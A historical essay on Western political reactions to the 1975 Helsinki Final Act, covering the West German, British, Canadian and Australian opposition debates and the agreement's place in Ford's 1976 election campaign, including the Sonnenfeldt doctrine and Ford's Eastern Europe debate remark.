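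The same habit affected Solzhenitsyn's view of Helsinki. He expected Moscow to sign and go on arresting people, and it did. But the "slavery forever" he warned of ended fourteen years later, when the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989. After the signing he continued to encourage Eastern European exiles. In *Appeal to Conference of Peoples Enslaved by Communism*, written for a meeting in Strasbourg that September, Solzhenitsyn (1975) said their unity might be "the last hope of this continent" and asked them not to blame Russians for what communists had done.

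Solzhenitsyn's best forecasts were about Soviet weakness, and he largely abandoned them within a year. At the AFL-CIO dinner he had said that Marxism was already a joke among Soviet students and that a slow liberation was under way beneath the "cast-iron shell" of the system. In New York he said the economy could not support both its armies and its people. Economic trouble helped push Mikhail Gorbachev towards reform in the 1980s, although the West had never tried the boycott Solzhenitsyn wanted. In a March 1976 interview, alarmed by Western concessions, he said he could see only one path for the Soviet Union, "the flourishing of totalitarianism". Yet he also said that if Soviet citizens could freely read *The Gulag Archipelago*, communist ideology would not survive for long. A Moscow literary magazine began to print it in 1989, and the Communist Party lost power two years later.

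## Conservative opposition in West Germany, Britain and elsewhere in the West

On 25 July 1975, the day Ford met the sixteen ethnic leaders, members of the West German parliament returned from their summer recess to debate the Final Act. The opposition, the Christian Democratic Union and its Bavarian partner, the Christian Social Union (CDU/CSU), moved that the government should not sign. American critics had asked for the same thing in editorials and letters, but the CDU/CSU held nearly half the seats in parliament and expected to govern after the 1976 election.

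Chancellor Helmut Schmidt's coalition of Social Democrats and Free Democrats used its majority to defeat the motion, and Schmidt signed the Final Act in Helsinki a week later.

Many American critics wrote before they could see the text, but the West German opposition knew it well. The Bundestag's *Stenographischer Bericht, 183. Sitzung* (1975), the verbatim record of the debate, records that the foreign affairs committee had discussed the conference in ten sessions since the last election. Hans-Günter Hoppe, a Free Democrat, argued that the debate was a mistake because a special sitting on a document nobody had to ratify gave it something like the standing of a treaty, which was what Moscow wanted. Hartman and Kissinger had kept the text from the Senate for the same reason.

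### A border through one country

Richard Stücklen of the Christian Social Union said his party would not simply follow the allies, because Germany, unlike the United States, France and Britain, was divided. The West German constitution committed every government to seek reunification, and the constitutional court had confirmed this duty when it ruled on the treaty with East Germany. West Germany also held that only a freely negotiated peace settlement could finally fix Germany's borders. If Moscow passed off the Final Act as a substitute for that settlement, West Germany would lose a claim that no other Western country had.

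People were also killed at the border. Stücklen told the chamber that a few weeks earlier East Germany had begun putting up metal fences with automatic firing devices opposite Bavaria.

Werner Marx, who spoke first for the CDU/CSU, was glad that the text allowed frontiers to change peacefully and by agreement, but he thought this was obvious. He pointed out that the drafters had not tied such changes to self-determination. Any change would therefore need the consent of the East German government, which its citizens could not vote out. Marx concluded that, on the Soviet reading, the only way left to unity was a confederation of the two German states, which the East German leader Walter Ulbricht had proposed in the 1950s.

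Marx also objected to the wording of Principle III, whose German text forbids an *Anschlag* (assault) on a frontier. He said the Russian equivalent was much more elastic, and that a commentator in the Soviet newspaper *Izvestia* had just applied it to policies Moscow disliked. Soviet officials could then call a speech in favour of reunification an assault on East Germany's border.

Genscher, the foreign minister, had already asked his colleagues not to connect the word with reunification, even in their thoughts. Marx agreed but said the Soviet side was making the connection.

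Genscher's legal answer was strong. Principle III ruled out changing frontiers by force or threat, which West Germany had already renounced. The Final Act also did not affect existing treaties or the rights of the four wartime allies over Germany as a whole. He added that, despite some fears, the conference had not become a conference about Germany, and that the opposition should not turn it into one afterwards.

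West Germany normally extended its treaties to West Berlin by a special procedure, but it could not use this for the Final Act, which was not a treaty. To cover the city, its negotiators instead obtained a sentence in which the signatories promised to secure the benefits of the conference throughout Europe. Schmidt called out "Ha, ha!" when Marx said that his party's constant pressure deserved some of the credit.

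### When declarations of intent became treaties

Ford's defenders treated the Final Act's lack of legal force as a safeguard. Marx thought it was a poor one, citing the "declarations of intent" that Egon Bahr, adviser to Chancellor Willy Brandt, had worked out with Gromyko in Moscow in the spring of 1970. The West German foreign minister of the time told parliament that the declarations did not bind the country in international law. But the first four sentences then became the treaty with the Soviet Union, and the tenth, which welcomed a European security conference, led to the CSCE.

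Marx's argument was better than any the American newspapers had made about legal status, because he described how a political promise can commit a government before anyone votes on it. But it proves less than he wanted, because the declarations of 1970 became binding only after parliament approved a treaty in 1972, and most CDU/CSU members abstained in that vote.

Brandt, by then only the chairman of the Social Democrats, also rejected the story that Bahr had given Moscow the conference as a gift. He said that NATO's council had decided the Western position, and that Moscow had originally wanted to dissolve the alliances and get the Americans out of Europe. Instead, it had accepted the United States and Canada as full participants.

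Marx also complained that East and West had agreed on words without agreeing on what they meant. Against the government, he cited a 1973 speech to the conference by Genscher's predecessor, Walter Scheel. Scheel had said that the conference would succeed only if the participants meant the same thing by the same words, and that otherwise they should honestly say they needed more time. Two days before the debate, Radio Moscow had described the principles on relations between states as the core of the document and called the passages on culture, information and human contacts "formulas".

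The CDU/CSU also had recent experience of promises like those in basket three. West Germany's treaty with Czechoslovakia had come with an assurance that Prague would look favourably on applications to travel or join relatives. Marx said that Czechoslovakia had let far fewer ethnic Germans leave since then than before. He called basket three "a supermarket of dummies", meaning the empty packages in a shop window.

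Stücklen read out a notice in East Germany's official gazette of February 1975 that the country had ratified the United Nations covenant on civil and political rights. Under Article 12 of the covenant, everyone is free to leave any country, including their own, but East German guards went on shooting at people who tried to leave. Stücklen asked what anyone could expect from vague statements of intent if a ratified treaty had not opened the border.

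The question was fair, and the coalition had little evidence against him. But his example also weakened the complaint that basket three was not legally binding. East Germany ignored binding promises too, so a treaty would not obviously have done better. Either kind of agreement depended on someone holding the East German government to what it had signed.

Brandt told the chamber that he intended to cite the document on suitable occasions, and that he feared there would be many. Schmidt argued that governments could hardly carry out promises they had not yet signed, and that the 1977 review meeting would put all of them under some pressure to show results.

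The government's case was weakest on troop reductions. Marx and the CDU/CSU group leader, Carstens, recalled that the West had once meant to link the security conference to the force reduction talks in Vienna. Those talks were now stalled while Soviet armaments grew. When Genscher said that the two negotiations had deliberately begun at about the same time, Carstens interrupted, "That was all!" Brandt conceded that the Final Act's military measures were rather modest.

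### "They have no Germany problem"

Schmidt answered mostly by asking who agreed with the opposition. The Italian and Belgian prime ministers, Aldo Moro and Leo Tindemans, were both Christian Democrats, and Moro would sign twice, once for Italy and once for the European Community. Schmidt said the CDU/CSU had isolated itself from every larger party in Europe and would isolate West Germany too if it came to power. The Social Democrats laughed when Stücklen objected that Christian Democrats had no worldwide organisation like the Socialist International.

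The text of the motion helped Schmidt because it said that important parts of the Final Act served "a worldwide deception about the true security situation". Schmidt asked whether Ford, Wilson and the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, were all guilty of deceiving the world, and how a CDU/CSU chancellor would explain this to them over the next few days.

Carstens stood by the sentence. He said that the Final Act banned interference in other states' affairs but did not mention the outside money supporting the Communists in Portugal or the outside weapons supporting them in Angola, and that it praised human rights without mentioning the shooting at the German border. He added that Moscow understood peaceful coexistence as a way to continue the struggle by every means short of war, and that Western voters might not realise this.

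Alois Mertes of the CDU gave the best reply to the charge of isolation when he shouted, during Schmidt's speech, that the other Christian Democrats had no Germany or Berlin problem. Stücklen tried to show that the party had friends abroad by reading out criticism from the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, *Le Figaro*, *The Economist* and the *New York Times*, and by quoting George Meany, the president of the AFL-CIO. Marx had ended his speech with a long passage from Solzhenitsyn's address to Meany's union dinner. The German opposition thus took some of its best lines from the American one, but these allies were editors, a union leader and a novelist. Neither Stücklen nor Carstens named a party in another Western country that wanted its government to refuse.

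Their opponents suspected that the motion had as much to do with unity within the CDU/CSU as with Helsinki. Hoppe said the party had usually managed to agree on abstaining in foreign policy but was now uniting behind a no vote, partly to satisfy Bavaria. Brandt thought the party now cared more about unity than content. Helmut Kohl, the CDU chairman and candidate for chancellor, was absent, and Schmidt said Kohl had not commented on the substance of the conference at all. When Brandt blamed the state of Europe on "Hitler and his helpers", Franz Josef Strauß, the combative leader of the CSU, called out that Stalin had been one of the helpers.

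These were partisan judgments, but Schmidt could cite a CDU chancellor in support. In 1967 Kurt Georg Kiesinger had warned parliament that a purely defensive policy would weaken the country's position every year, because time was not on its side. Carstens had no convincing account of what would follow a refusal to sign in 1975. He conceded that Moscow had not achieved all its aims and that it was good that the Americans and Canadians were taking part. A West German veto might have wrecked the summit five days before it opened, and would have been a far bolder step than an American newspaper's call for Ford to stay at home.

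### How the CDU/CSU came to accept it

The CDU/CSU narrowly failed to win power in 1976, and it gradually began to use the Final Act it had opposed. East Germans were citing it in their applications to leave, which made it hard to keep calling basket three worthless. Before the review meeting of 1977, the CDU/CSU group published a white paper on human rights in East Germany and the treatment of Germans elsewhere in Eastern Europe. By then the CDU/CSU was complaining that Schmidt's government did too little to hold the East to its promises.

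When Kohl became chancellor in October 1982, he kept Genscher as foreign minister and continued the policy. In 1983 his government joined the agreement that closed the next review meeting, in Madrid. In November 1990, seven weeks after reunification, Kohl signed the Charter of Paris, which built on the Final Act and gave the CSCE permanent institutions.

The fear that Helsinki would close the German question proved wrong, though Marx was right that the East German government would never agree to give up its state while it could avoid an election. The clause on peaceful change became useful only after that government collapsed and East Germans voted freely in March 1990.

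### A qualified welcome in the House of Commons

The British Conservatives, who were also in opposition, likewise insisted on a debate before the summit. It took place on 15 July, when the text was still not public. Hansard (1975), the official record, shows their foreign affairs spokesman, Reginald Maudling, complaining that the largest meeting of heads of government in history was about to take place and that no man on a bus in Tooting or Balham could say what it was for.

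Maudling nevertheless supported the conference. He set five conditions:

- The West must not let down its guard.
- The text must contain more than platitudes.
- Both sides must gain fairly.
- The agreement must not push the trouble out of Europe into the Indian Ocean.
- There must be some confidence that it would work in practice.

He believed that all five could be met. He doubted that Moscow would gain much on frontiers, since nobody in the West proposed to change them by force. He thought that critics were confusing frontiers with one country dominating another, and that nothing in the agreement made domination easier.

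Some of his colleagues were much angrier. Maurice Macmillan, a former minister and the son of a prime minister, said that the Soviets might call the conference "Operation something for nothing". Winston Churchill, grandson of the wartime leader, wanted Moscow to stop interfering in Portugal and to admit that invading Czechoslovakia had been a mistake. Otherwise, he warned, Western leaders might be signing "a second Munich Agreement", a reference to the 1938 deal that gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia. Patrick Cormack called it a sham for governments that suppressed religion to promise religious freedom.

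Julian Amery disliked the idea of middle-aged statesmen toasting one another in champagne while democracy was in danger in Portugal. He would have preferred to end the conference with a meeting of foreign ministers. But since Britain's partners in the European Community wanted a summit, he thought the government was right to go along with them.

Amery also asked whether the text changed Britain's position on the Baltic states, and whether it ruled out the Brezhnev doctrine, under which Moscow claimed a right to intervene in other communist countries. Roy Hattersley, the Foreign Office minister, answered that Britain recognised the Baltic states as part of the Soviet Union de facto but not de jure, and that this would not change. Earlier that afternoon he had told another Conservative that the question of the doctrine's compatibility with the text was "not appropriate", but by the end of the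 debate he said that Principle IV specifically repudiated the doctrine.

Britain had less to lose over the Baltic states than the United States. Wilson's previous government had used Baltic gold held in London to settle British claims against the Soviet Union, while the United States had protected Baltic assets.

Other Conservatives thought the West had gained more than it gave up. Iain Sproat argued that the West had conceded nothing in basket three, because it already allowed everything it was asking Moscow to allow. He described the whole agreement as "Gulliverisation", meaning that its many small threads were each too weak to hold the Soviet Union but together would have some restraining effect. Peter Blaker said the conference would not put a seal on the occupation of Eastern Europe "unless we in the West keep saying that that is so". Genscher made a similar argument to the Bundestag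 ten days later.

Blaker knew not to take Soviet documents at face value. The day before, he had looked up the Soviet constitution and found that it guaranteed freedom of speech and of the press, and in theory gave every republic, including Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania, the right to secede.

Critics could not easily dismiss Hattersley's claim that governments had already let some divided families reunite in expectation of the agreement, though he gave no figures. Part of his job was to give Eastern European ambassadors the names of such families. He relied for enforcement on world opinion and the "odium" that would fall on governments that broke their word. Eldon Griffiths, closing for the Conservatives, thought this the weakest part of Hattersley's speech and doubted that odium would get a Jewish woman out of the Soviet Union to join her husband. Griffiths still summed up his party's attitude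 as a "qualified welcome".

### Thatcher at Chelsea

Margaret Thatcher had led the Conservatives for less than six months and had little experience of foreign policy. On 26 July, the day after the Bundestag debate, she gave a much colder account of détente than Maudling had. Thatcher (1975), in *Speech to Chelsea Conservative Association (attacking detente)*, focused on the military balance. She said the Soviet Union spent 20 per cent more than the United States on military research, 25 per cent more on weapons and equipment, and 60 per cent more on strategic nuclear forces. She added that it had more nuclear submarines than the rest of the world's navies combined.

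Thatcher quoted Brezhnev, who had said in 1972 that peaceful coexistence did not mean relaxing the ideological struggle and that this struggle might become sharper. Carstens had made the same point in Bonn without quoting him. Thatcher also argued, perhaps drawing on Solzhenitsyn, whom she praised, that a government that denies freedom to its own people will have few scruples about denying it to others.

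Her demands were general. She said a "flood of words" from a summit would mean nothing without some positive action to show that Soviet attitudes were changing. She wanted people and ideas to move freely, and Soviet citizens to be able to read British newspapers and visit Britain. She thought the West should be ready to give and take "but not to give something for nothing".

Thatcher attacked Helsinki but did not ask Wilson to refuse to sign or to stay away. Near the end of her speech, she said that the West must never let "the momentum of reconciliation" slacken. She agreed with Carstens and Strauß about Soviet intentions, but drew the milder conclusion that Britain should keep up its defences and judge Moscow by what it did next.

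*Mrs. Thatcher and détente* (1975), a leading article in the conservative weekly *The Spectator*, called Thatcher's speech the strongest breath of common sense in British foreign policy for many years. It also complained that few voices regularly defended Western interests, which suggests that the harder view was not yet the norm, even among Conservatives.

Opposing the signing would have been awkward for the Conservatives in any case. A Conservative government had opened the negotiations for Britain in 1973, with Alec Douglas-Home as foreign secretary. Macmillan had belonged to that government, as Hattersley reminded him. The party had also just campaigned to keep Britain in the European Community, whose nine members had negotiated together and were all going to sign.

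### Canada, Australia and China

Canada, the only other participant outside Europe, had more than half a million people of Ukrainian origin and roughly 60,000 of Baltic origin, and both communities had relatives under Soviet rule. Canada's Baltic policy resembled Britain's, and Baltic Canadians, like Baltic Americans, wanted to be sure that their government's policy would not change with the signing. Ukrainian Canadians, like Ukrainian Americans, had no such policy to defend and campaigned more for prisoners such as Valentyn Moroz and for relatives who wanted to emigrate. Both communities stood to gain from basket three's provisions for reuniting families, on which Canadian negotiators had worked hard. Their protests did not lead any party to demand that Pierre Trudeau refuse to sign.

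Australia did not take part in the CSCE, but in 1974 Gough Whitlam's Labor government recognised the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania as lawful. Baltic Americans suspected Kissinger of preparing the same step, and Australia's decision showed Baltic exiles that their fears were realistic. Baltic Australians protested, the conservative opposition took up their cause, and the Senate censured the foreign minister. Malcolm Fraser's conservative government withdrew the recognition in December 1975, within days of winning an election.

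Whitlam had changed Australia's legal policy, so the opposition could promise to change it back. Ford's critics had nothing so definite to reverse after 1 August, because he had not changed American policy.

The Chinese government encouraged Western critics because it wanted a strong NATO to keep Soviet divisions in Europe. China had fought the Soviet Union on their border in 1969. Chinese officials mocked the security conference as a conference on insecurity and told Western visitors that détente was a Soviet trick. They especially courted conservative politicians. Kohl went to China in September 1974, and Strauß met Mao Zedong there in January 1975. When Ford visited Beijing that December, Deng Xiaoping publicly warned him that talk of détente could not hide the growing danger of war.

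This probably changed few minds, since Strauß was already convinced of the Soviet threat. Beijing's reasons also differed from the exiles'. It objected that the West might relax its guard, and had no interest in the free movement of people and ideas.

### Why only one party voted against signing

| Country | Main critics | What they wanted | Position of the main opposition party |
|---|---|---|---|
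| West Germany | CDU/CSU | No signature | Formal motion against signing |
| Britain | Conservative backbenchers, Thatcher | Soviet action in return, strong defences | Qualified welcome |
| United States | Newspapers, ethnic organisations, senators of both parties | No signature, or a statement on the Baltic states | No common position in 1975 |
| Canada | Baltic and Ukrainian organisations | No recognition of the annexation, help for relatives and prisoners | No campaign against signing |
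| Australia (not a participant) | Baltic organisations, conservative opposition | An end to the 1974 recognition | Promise to reverse it |

The CDU/CSU differed from Moro, Tindemans and Thatcher because the East-West frontier ran through its own country and because it had been arguing over the same issues since 1970. Brandt's treaties with the East had already divided West German politics, so the CDU/CSU had its arguments, experts and grievances ready when the Final Act arrived. Schmidt could reasonably call the motion a continuation of that quarrel. Dislike of communism does not explain the difference, because Moro and Tindemans led anti-communist parties and signed, and Thatcher distrusted Moscow as much as Carstens did.

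Exiles everywhere felt strongly about Helsinki, but they were small minorities, and most of their neighbours had no relatives behind the border. They could win sympathetic speeches and written assurances from politicians who still intended to support the summit. In Australia they won more because a government had taken a specific step that offended them, and an opposition party could reverse it with little political risk.

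The British Conservatives had helped to start the conference, so they could not easily call it a fraud two years later. Ford's party had been in office throughout the negotiations, but this did not protect him in the same way, because Republicans could attack him without bringing down the government.

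## Ford's public defence and the 1976 election

Republicans found the Final Act easy to attack because Ford's government had hardly tried to explain it. Kissinger, who would normally have explained it, did not think the conference was worth much. On 15 August 1974, six days into Ford's presidency, Kissinger told him that "we never wanted it but we went along with the Europeans", according to Wikisource's record of the conversation, *Ford, Kissinger*. The main remaining dispute was over freedom of movement. Kissinger called it "meaningless" and "a grandstand play to the left", though the notes are terse and he may have meant the whole conference.

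### Two years of saying little

Nixon had been sceptical of the conference too, according to the Office of the Historian. Richmond writes that American diplomats at the talks had instructions to support the allies without confronting the Soviets.

Kissinger made his best-known remark about the conference, "They can write it in Swahili for all I care", at a staff meeting in December 1974, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of Secretary of State Kissinger’s Staff Meeting*. He was furious that France had just joined Moscow in a communiqué that looked forward to a concluding summit, after the Europeans had spent months stopping Washington from saying anything similar. He thought the conference could "never end up with a meaningful document", but he did care about allied discipline. He suspected that Western European leaders would each make their own bargain with Brezhnev, and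 had told Schmidt a week earlier that the only question was which of them would sell out first. He had his staff draft a protest to Paris.

*Heresy from Lesser Voices*, in the London Review of Books, describes him dealing behind the scenes with Soviet diplomats to counteract some Western efforts. When the allies pressed Moscow for more on the free exchange of information, he complained that they were "getting totally obnoxious".

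By late May 1975 the negotiations were almost over, but Kissinger still wanted to slow them down. He advised Ford to offer Moscow no more concessions and to let the American negotiators "drag just a bit behind the Europeans". Ford agreed that they should "hang back". Brezhnev had said he would not visit the United States before the conference ended, and Kissinger saw no harm in that. "We are better off domestically on our anti-Soviet line," he told Ford, according to the Office of the Historian. About nine weeks later, in Helsinki, Ford asked Americans to see the summit as an achievement.

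The administration had a respectable reason for keeping quiet. Snyder explains that it did not want Americans to conclude that the Cold War was over, because Congress might then cut arms spending and bring troops home from Europe, as Mansfield kept proposing. Ford was still worried about this on his way to the summit, and on 28 July he warned Schmidt that Congress might push for cuts again with the conference out of the way, according to *Helsinki Summit, July 20–August 8, 1975*. Schmidt offered to pace the troop talks to suit Ford's "domestic necessities".

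Playing down the conference worked until people asked why a president should attend it. The administration then had to make a case for the conference after treating it with indifference for two years.

### Explaining it in July

The White House prepared its defence late. The National Security Council staff had written a note on the document's legal status on 2 July. On 19 July Scowcroft asked Clift to update it "urgently for the President", and two days later Clift produced his account of the three disclaimers, Ford's best legal argument. Scowcroft went over the details with Ford on 25 July, the day Ford met the ethnic leaders and the day before he left. By then the Wall Street Journal had told him not to go. Ford must already have known the main point of the argument, because his press office had been making it since June.

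Kissinger described the larger problem well in the summit briefing paper, which Clift had drafted. He told Ford that the first judgments of the conference would depend on which side was better at spreading its version of events. The solemn ceremony and the simple message that peace had arrived would both help Moscow. The West had "a more complex story to tell": the achievements were modest, the proof lay in the future, and the allies still needed strong defences. This advice was sensible, but it would have been more useful to Ford a year earlier.

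In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger also prepared Ford for his meetings with Brezhnev. He expected critics at home to attack the president for signing "what appears to many to be a meaningless document", an opinion Kissinger himself had held in December. Ford was to say that he would defend the results as standards of behaviour, and to remind Brezhnev that the United States had "long ago accepted the existing borders", apart from its special rights in Germany and Berlin. It is not clear whether Ford used this last line, but it made no exception for the Baltic states, so Baltic Americans would have had good reason to object to it.

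In public Ford consistently gave the agreement a qualified defence. At Andrews Air Force Base on 26 July, in the speech from which he dropped the Baltic sentence, he said that the outcome "remains to be tested". The agreement might be a long stride or a short step, he said, but it was "at least a forward step for freedom". The text is in the Department of State Bulletin's *Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, Helsinki* (1975). The next day he told American soldiers in West Germany that he would not let the armed forces be weakened.

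These remarks were honest, but they gave an undecided listener little reason to support the trip. Ford also had to assure Baltic Americans that the Final Act changed nothing while explaining to everyone else what difference it would make.

### The letters and the polls

In a White House sample of letters about the agreement, 558 were against it and 32 were for it, so about 95 per cent were opposed. The opponents included John Stang, commander-in-chief of the Veterans of Foreign Wars, who called the agreement a "gratuitous write-off of Eastern Europe".

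The mail sample is a poor guide to what most Americans thought, because angry people were more likely to write and the Baltic organisations had been running letter campaigns since March. Pollsters seldom asked about the conference itself, but when they asked general questions in the mid-1970s about negotiating arms limits with Moscow, majorities were usually in favour. The 32 supportive letters are perhaps more revealing than the 558 critical ones. Almost nobody felt strongly that Ford should go to Helsinki, so he could expect little credit for going.

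Ford's approval fell that summer. Kline (2014) argues in *The Promises We Keep*, an undergraduate thesis, that Ford lost approval immediately after the conference because he failed to explain what he had signed. Gallup measured his approval at about 52 per cent in late June and about 45 per cent in the first days of August, and it stayed in the mid-forties until late autumn.

The agreement probably accounts for only part of the drop in Ford's rating, though the timing fits. His rating was unusually high in June because in May he had sent marines to recover the Mayaguez, an American merchant ship that Cambodian forces had seized, and a boost like that tends to fade. Ford's refusal to see Solzhenitsyn also received heavy newspaper coverage for much of July. Gallup began its August interviews on the day of the signing, before most people could have read much about it.

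### The speech in Finlandia Hall

The leaders drew lots for their speaking order. Wilson spoke first and Brezhnev thirteenth. Ford spoke twenty-sixth, on the morning of 1 August. He had asked his speechwriters to emphasise "hope" and, against Kissinger's advice, to make the language stronger. The Associated Press reported a week later that he had overruled Kissinger.

Addressing the Eastern governments directly, Ford promised to spare no effort to ease tensions, but told them to recognise Americans' "deep devotion" to human rights and fundamental freedoms. He warned that people in Europe and North America were tired of empty words and unfulfilled promises. In the best-known passage, he said that history would judge the conference "not by the promises we make, but by the promises we keep".

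Kissinger cabled Washington that many delegates considered Ford's speech the most forceful statement of the Western view in the three days. When Gaston Thorn, the prime minister of Luxembourg, praised it, Kissinger replied that a man from the moon who walked in would think he was at a Western conference. The Los Angeles Times called it "probably Mr. Ford's most impressive speech".

Other people at the summit were less sure who had won. In a log reprinted by the Office of the Historian, Jan Lodal of the National Security Council staff called the opening day "surreal", with heads of state milling about as if at a convention of the Shriners, an American fraternal order. When he asked Wilson how Brezhnev looked, Wilson said Brezhnev ought to be pretty happy, because "he got what he wanted here".

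At home the speech changed few minds. Most critics had objected to Ford's presence in Helsinki, and a speech given there could not answer that objection. He also left out the Baltic states, although a Lithuanian leader had asked him a week earlier to repeat his assurance in that hall. Above all, he was asking people to wait and see, and many thought they already had enough evidence to judge. A Chicago Daily News columnist wrote on the day of the signing that fifty years of experience showed the Soviets had "no intention of seriously honoring any substantive part" of the declaration. The New York Times called Ford's visit a "misguided and empty trip".

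Even one of the communist signatories had doubts about whether the Final Act would be carried out. In Bucharest the next day, Ford told the Romanian president, Nicolae Ceaușescu, that he expected honest efforts to carry it out, though he might be overoptimistic. Ceaușescu replied that he was an optimist by nature but "not really all that optimistic" this time.

Kissinger told the Polish foreign minister on 28 July that détente would prove irreversible despite "present tendencies", and that things should be quieter in the United States after the 1976 elections.

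### Reagan and the word "détente"

Reagan lost the first Republican primaries of 1976, beginning with a narrow defeat in New Hampshire. In Florida he began to attack Ford's foreign policy much harder, especially détente, Kissinger and the negotiations to hand over the Panama Canal. On 1 March, eight days before the Florida vote, Ford told a television interviewer in Miami that he no longer used the word "détente" and preferred "peace through strength".

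Ford dropped the word "détente" but not the whole policy. He kept selling grain to the Soviet Union and kept the arms negotiators at work, although he was in no hurry to sign a second strategic arms treaty before the election. The Small Wars Journal therefore overstates the change when it writes that détente had become so toxic that Ford had to abandon it completely during the primaries. Dropping the word was still a mistake, because it suggested that Reagan was right about the policy, and conservatives gave Ford no credit for it.

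Ford won the Florida primary, but Reagan won his first victory in North Carolina on 23 March. On 31 March, Reagan gave a half-hour address on national television. He asked why the president had travelled halfway round the world to sign the Helsinki pact, and said that Americans had given away "freedom that was not ours to give".

Reagan gave Helsinki only a few sentences in that address and spent more time on government spending, military strength and Panama. Accounts of the North Carolina result usually credit the canal issue and Helms's local organisation. Reagan used the Final Act as one example in a longer argument that Ford and Kissinger were managing an American retreat. It was a useful example because Ford had gone to Helsinki in person after so many people had told him not to.

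### The "Sonnenfeldt doctrine"

The day before the North Carolina primary, the columnists Rowland Evans and Robert Novak reported in the Washington Post that Helmut Sonnenfeldt had told American ambassadors in Europe that the United States should favour an "organic union" between the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. The report gave Reagan a second example, and critics soon called the idea the Sonnenfeldt doctrine.

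Sonnenfeldt had spoken in London in mid-December 1975. The State Department cabled a summary of his remarks to embassies on 1 February, which is now in the *Eastern Europe* file of Marsh's papers at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. Sonnenfeldt argued that the Soviet Union held Eastern Europe by military power alone and had almost no genuine friends there, except possibly in Bulgaria. He considered this "inorganic, unnatural relationship" more dangerous to peace than the conflict between East and West, because it might one day explode into a third world war. He therefore wanted American policy to strive for "an evolution that makes the relationship between the Eastern Europeans and the Soviet Union" an organic one.

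In the next paragraph he explained that he meant that Washington should respond to the region's "clearly visible aspirations" for a more autonomous existence within a strong Soviet sphere of influence. He thought Poland and Hungary had achieved such autonomy.

Sonnenfeldt wanted Moscow to rule less by force and was not proposing that it absorb its allies. The summary does not contain the word "union", although it was not a verbatim record. But the columnists had some basis for their criticism, because he treated Eastern Europe as an area of natural Soviet interest and called Moscow's failure to win loyalty there "unfortunate". He also praised the Poles for overcoming their "romantic political inclinations", a remark few Polish Americans would have welcomed. Anyone who already believed that Ford had signed away Eastern Europe could read these comments as the policy behind his signature.

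The State Department handled the first questions badly. Its spokesman would not say whether the quotations were accurate, because the discussion was classified. He repudiated the column but refused to repudiate Sonnenfeldt, and he kept insisting that the United States did not accept anyone's "domination" of Eastern Europe. Reporters pointed out that the column was about an organic union, not domination.

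Ford had promised in July 1975 to put someone in charge of relations with ethnic groups, and had since appointed Myron Kuropas as a special assistant. On 26 March, Kuropas sent Marsh a "damage survey". Latvian, Czechoslovak, Hungarian and Lithuanian community leaders had already complained to Kuropas. Mazewski, who had told Ford in the Cabinet Room that staying away from Helsinki would be a catastrophe, had written to condemn Sonnenfeldt's position. Derwinski had met Kissinger and left "most unhappy". The Democratic Party's ethnic affairs office was mailing the column to its contacts before a platform meeting that weekend.

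Kuropas thought the affair had undermined the administration's efforts since Helsinki to win these leaders back. A month earlier, Ford had written to Estonian Americans that their fears about the Final Act were "groundless". Kuropas recommended that the president disavow Sonnenfeldt's position as strongly as possible, receive the Soviet dissident Leonid Plyushch, and consider supporting a bill to create a commission to monitor the Helsinki agreement. Marsh also cabled Cheney aboard Air Force One with advice from a man named Bryce, probably the veteran Republican strategist Bryce Harlow. Bryce warned that the affair could become a major issue within twelve hours, but thought Ford should wait to be asked about it.

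In his television address, Reagan said that Sonnenfeldt wanted the captive nations to give up any claim to sovereignty, and summed up the message as "slaves should accept their fate". Ford answered two days later at a meeting with ethnic organisations in Milwaukee, four days before the Wisconsin primary, which he won. He said American policy "in no sense accepts Soviet dominion of Eastern Europe". He also said that he had worked on his July 1975 statement on Helsinki himself and was very proud of it. The White House's *Compilation of Presidential Statements on Eastern Europe* (1976) reprints both remarks.

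The Helsinki agreement and the Sonnenfeldt doctrine had merged into one issue by then. Some critics later wrote as if the doctrine had been part of the agreement, though Sonnenfeldt spoke in London more than four months after the signing.

### Morality in foreign policy

Reagan won a string of primaries in May, and neither he nor Ford had a secure majority when the Republican convention opened in Kansas City in August. Reagan's supporters, with Helms prominent among them, proposed adding a section titled "Morality in Foreign Policy" to the party platform. In it, they commended Solzhenitsyn, whom Ford had declined to receive, as a "great beacon of human courage and morality", and rejected undue concessions and secret agreements. They also declared that agreements "such as the one signed in Helsinki" must not deprive people who lacked freedom of the hope of gaining it.

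The plank did not literally claim that the Final Act had done this, but delegates knew that Ford had signed it. Ford described the plank in his memoirs as a denunciation of his own foreign policy. Kissinger wanted to fight it, but Ford's political advisers did not. Ford had narrowly won a procedural vote forced by Reagan that same evening, 17 August, and a defeat on the platform could have cost him delegates before the nomination. His side let the plank pass on a voice vote. The following night he won the nomination by 1,187 votes to 1,070.

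The opposition's clearest political success of the campaign was a Republican platform that criticised President Ford's most prominent diplomatic act. Ford accepted it because he could not be sure of winning a vote on it in his own party.

### The debate of 6 October

Jimmy Carter also attacked Kissinger's secretive diplomacy, but he could criticise Ford for failing to hold Moscow to the Final Act without rejecting the agreement itself. When the Democratic convention ended in July, Carter led Ford by 33 points in the polls. Ford gambled on challenging him to televised debates, the first since 1960, according to History News Network's *The President Who Deserves the Credit for Reviving Presidential Debates*. By early October, Ford had almost closed the gap.

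The second debate was about foreign policy, and Ford's aides expected a question on Helsinki. They wrote him an answer denying that his policies accepted Soviet domination of Eastern Europe. In his own notes, Ford wrote "Sonnenfeldt Doctrine", followed by "There is none", underlined twice. On 24 September, he had told the Polish American Congress convention that the doctrine "never did exist and does not exist".

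In his question, Max Frankel of the New York Times listed recent Soviet gains and said that in Helsinki the United States had "virtually signed" an agreement accepting Russian dominance over Eastern Europe. Ford replied that the Vatican had signed too, and that the Pope would hardly have agreed to hand over Eastern Europe. He also mentioned the advance notice of military exercises. He then said, "There is no Soviet domination of Eastern Europe," and added that there never would be while he was president.

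Frankel, astonished, gave Ford a chance to correct himself. Ford replied that the Yugoslavs, the Romanians and the Poles did not consider themselves dominated, and that each of these countries was "independent, autonomous", as TIME reported. This was a fair description of Yugoslavia and partly true of Romania's foreign policy, but the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of troops in Poland.

Carter replied that Ford had failed to enforce basket three and had apparently just endorsed the Sonnenfeldt document. In a line quoted in The Digital Journalist's *25 Years of the Presidency*, he then said he would like to see Ford convince Polish Americans and Czech Americans that their ancestral countries were not under Soviet "domination and supervision".

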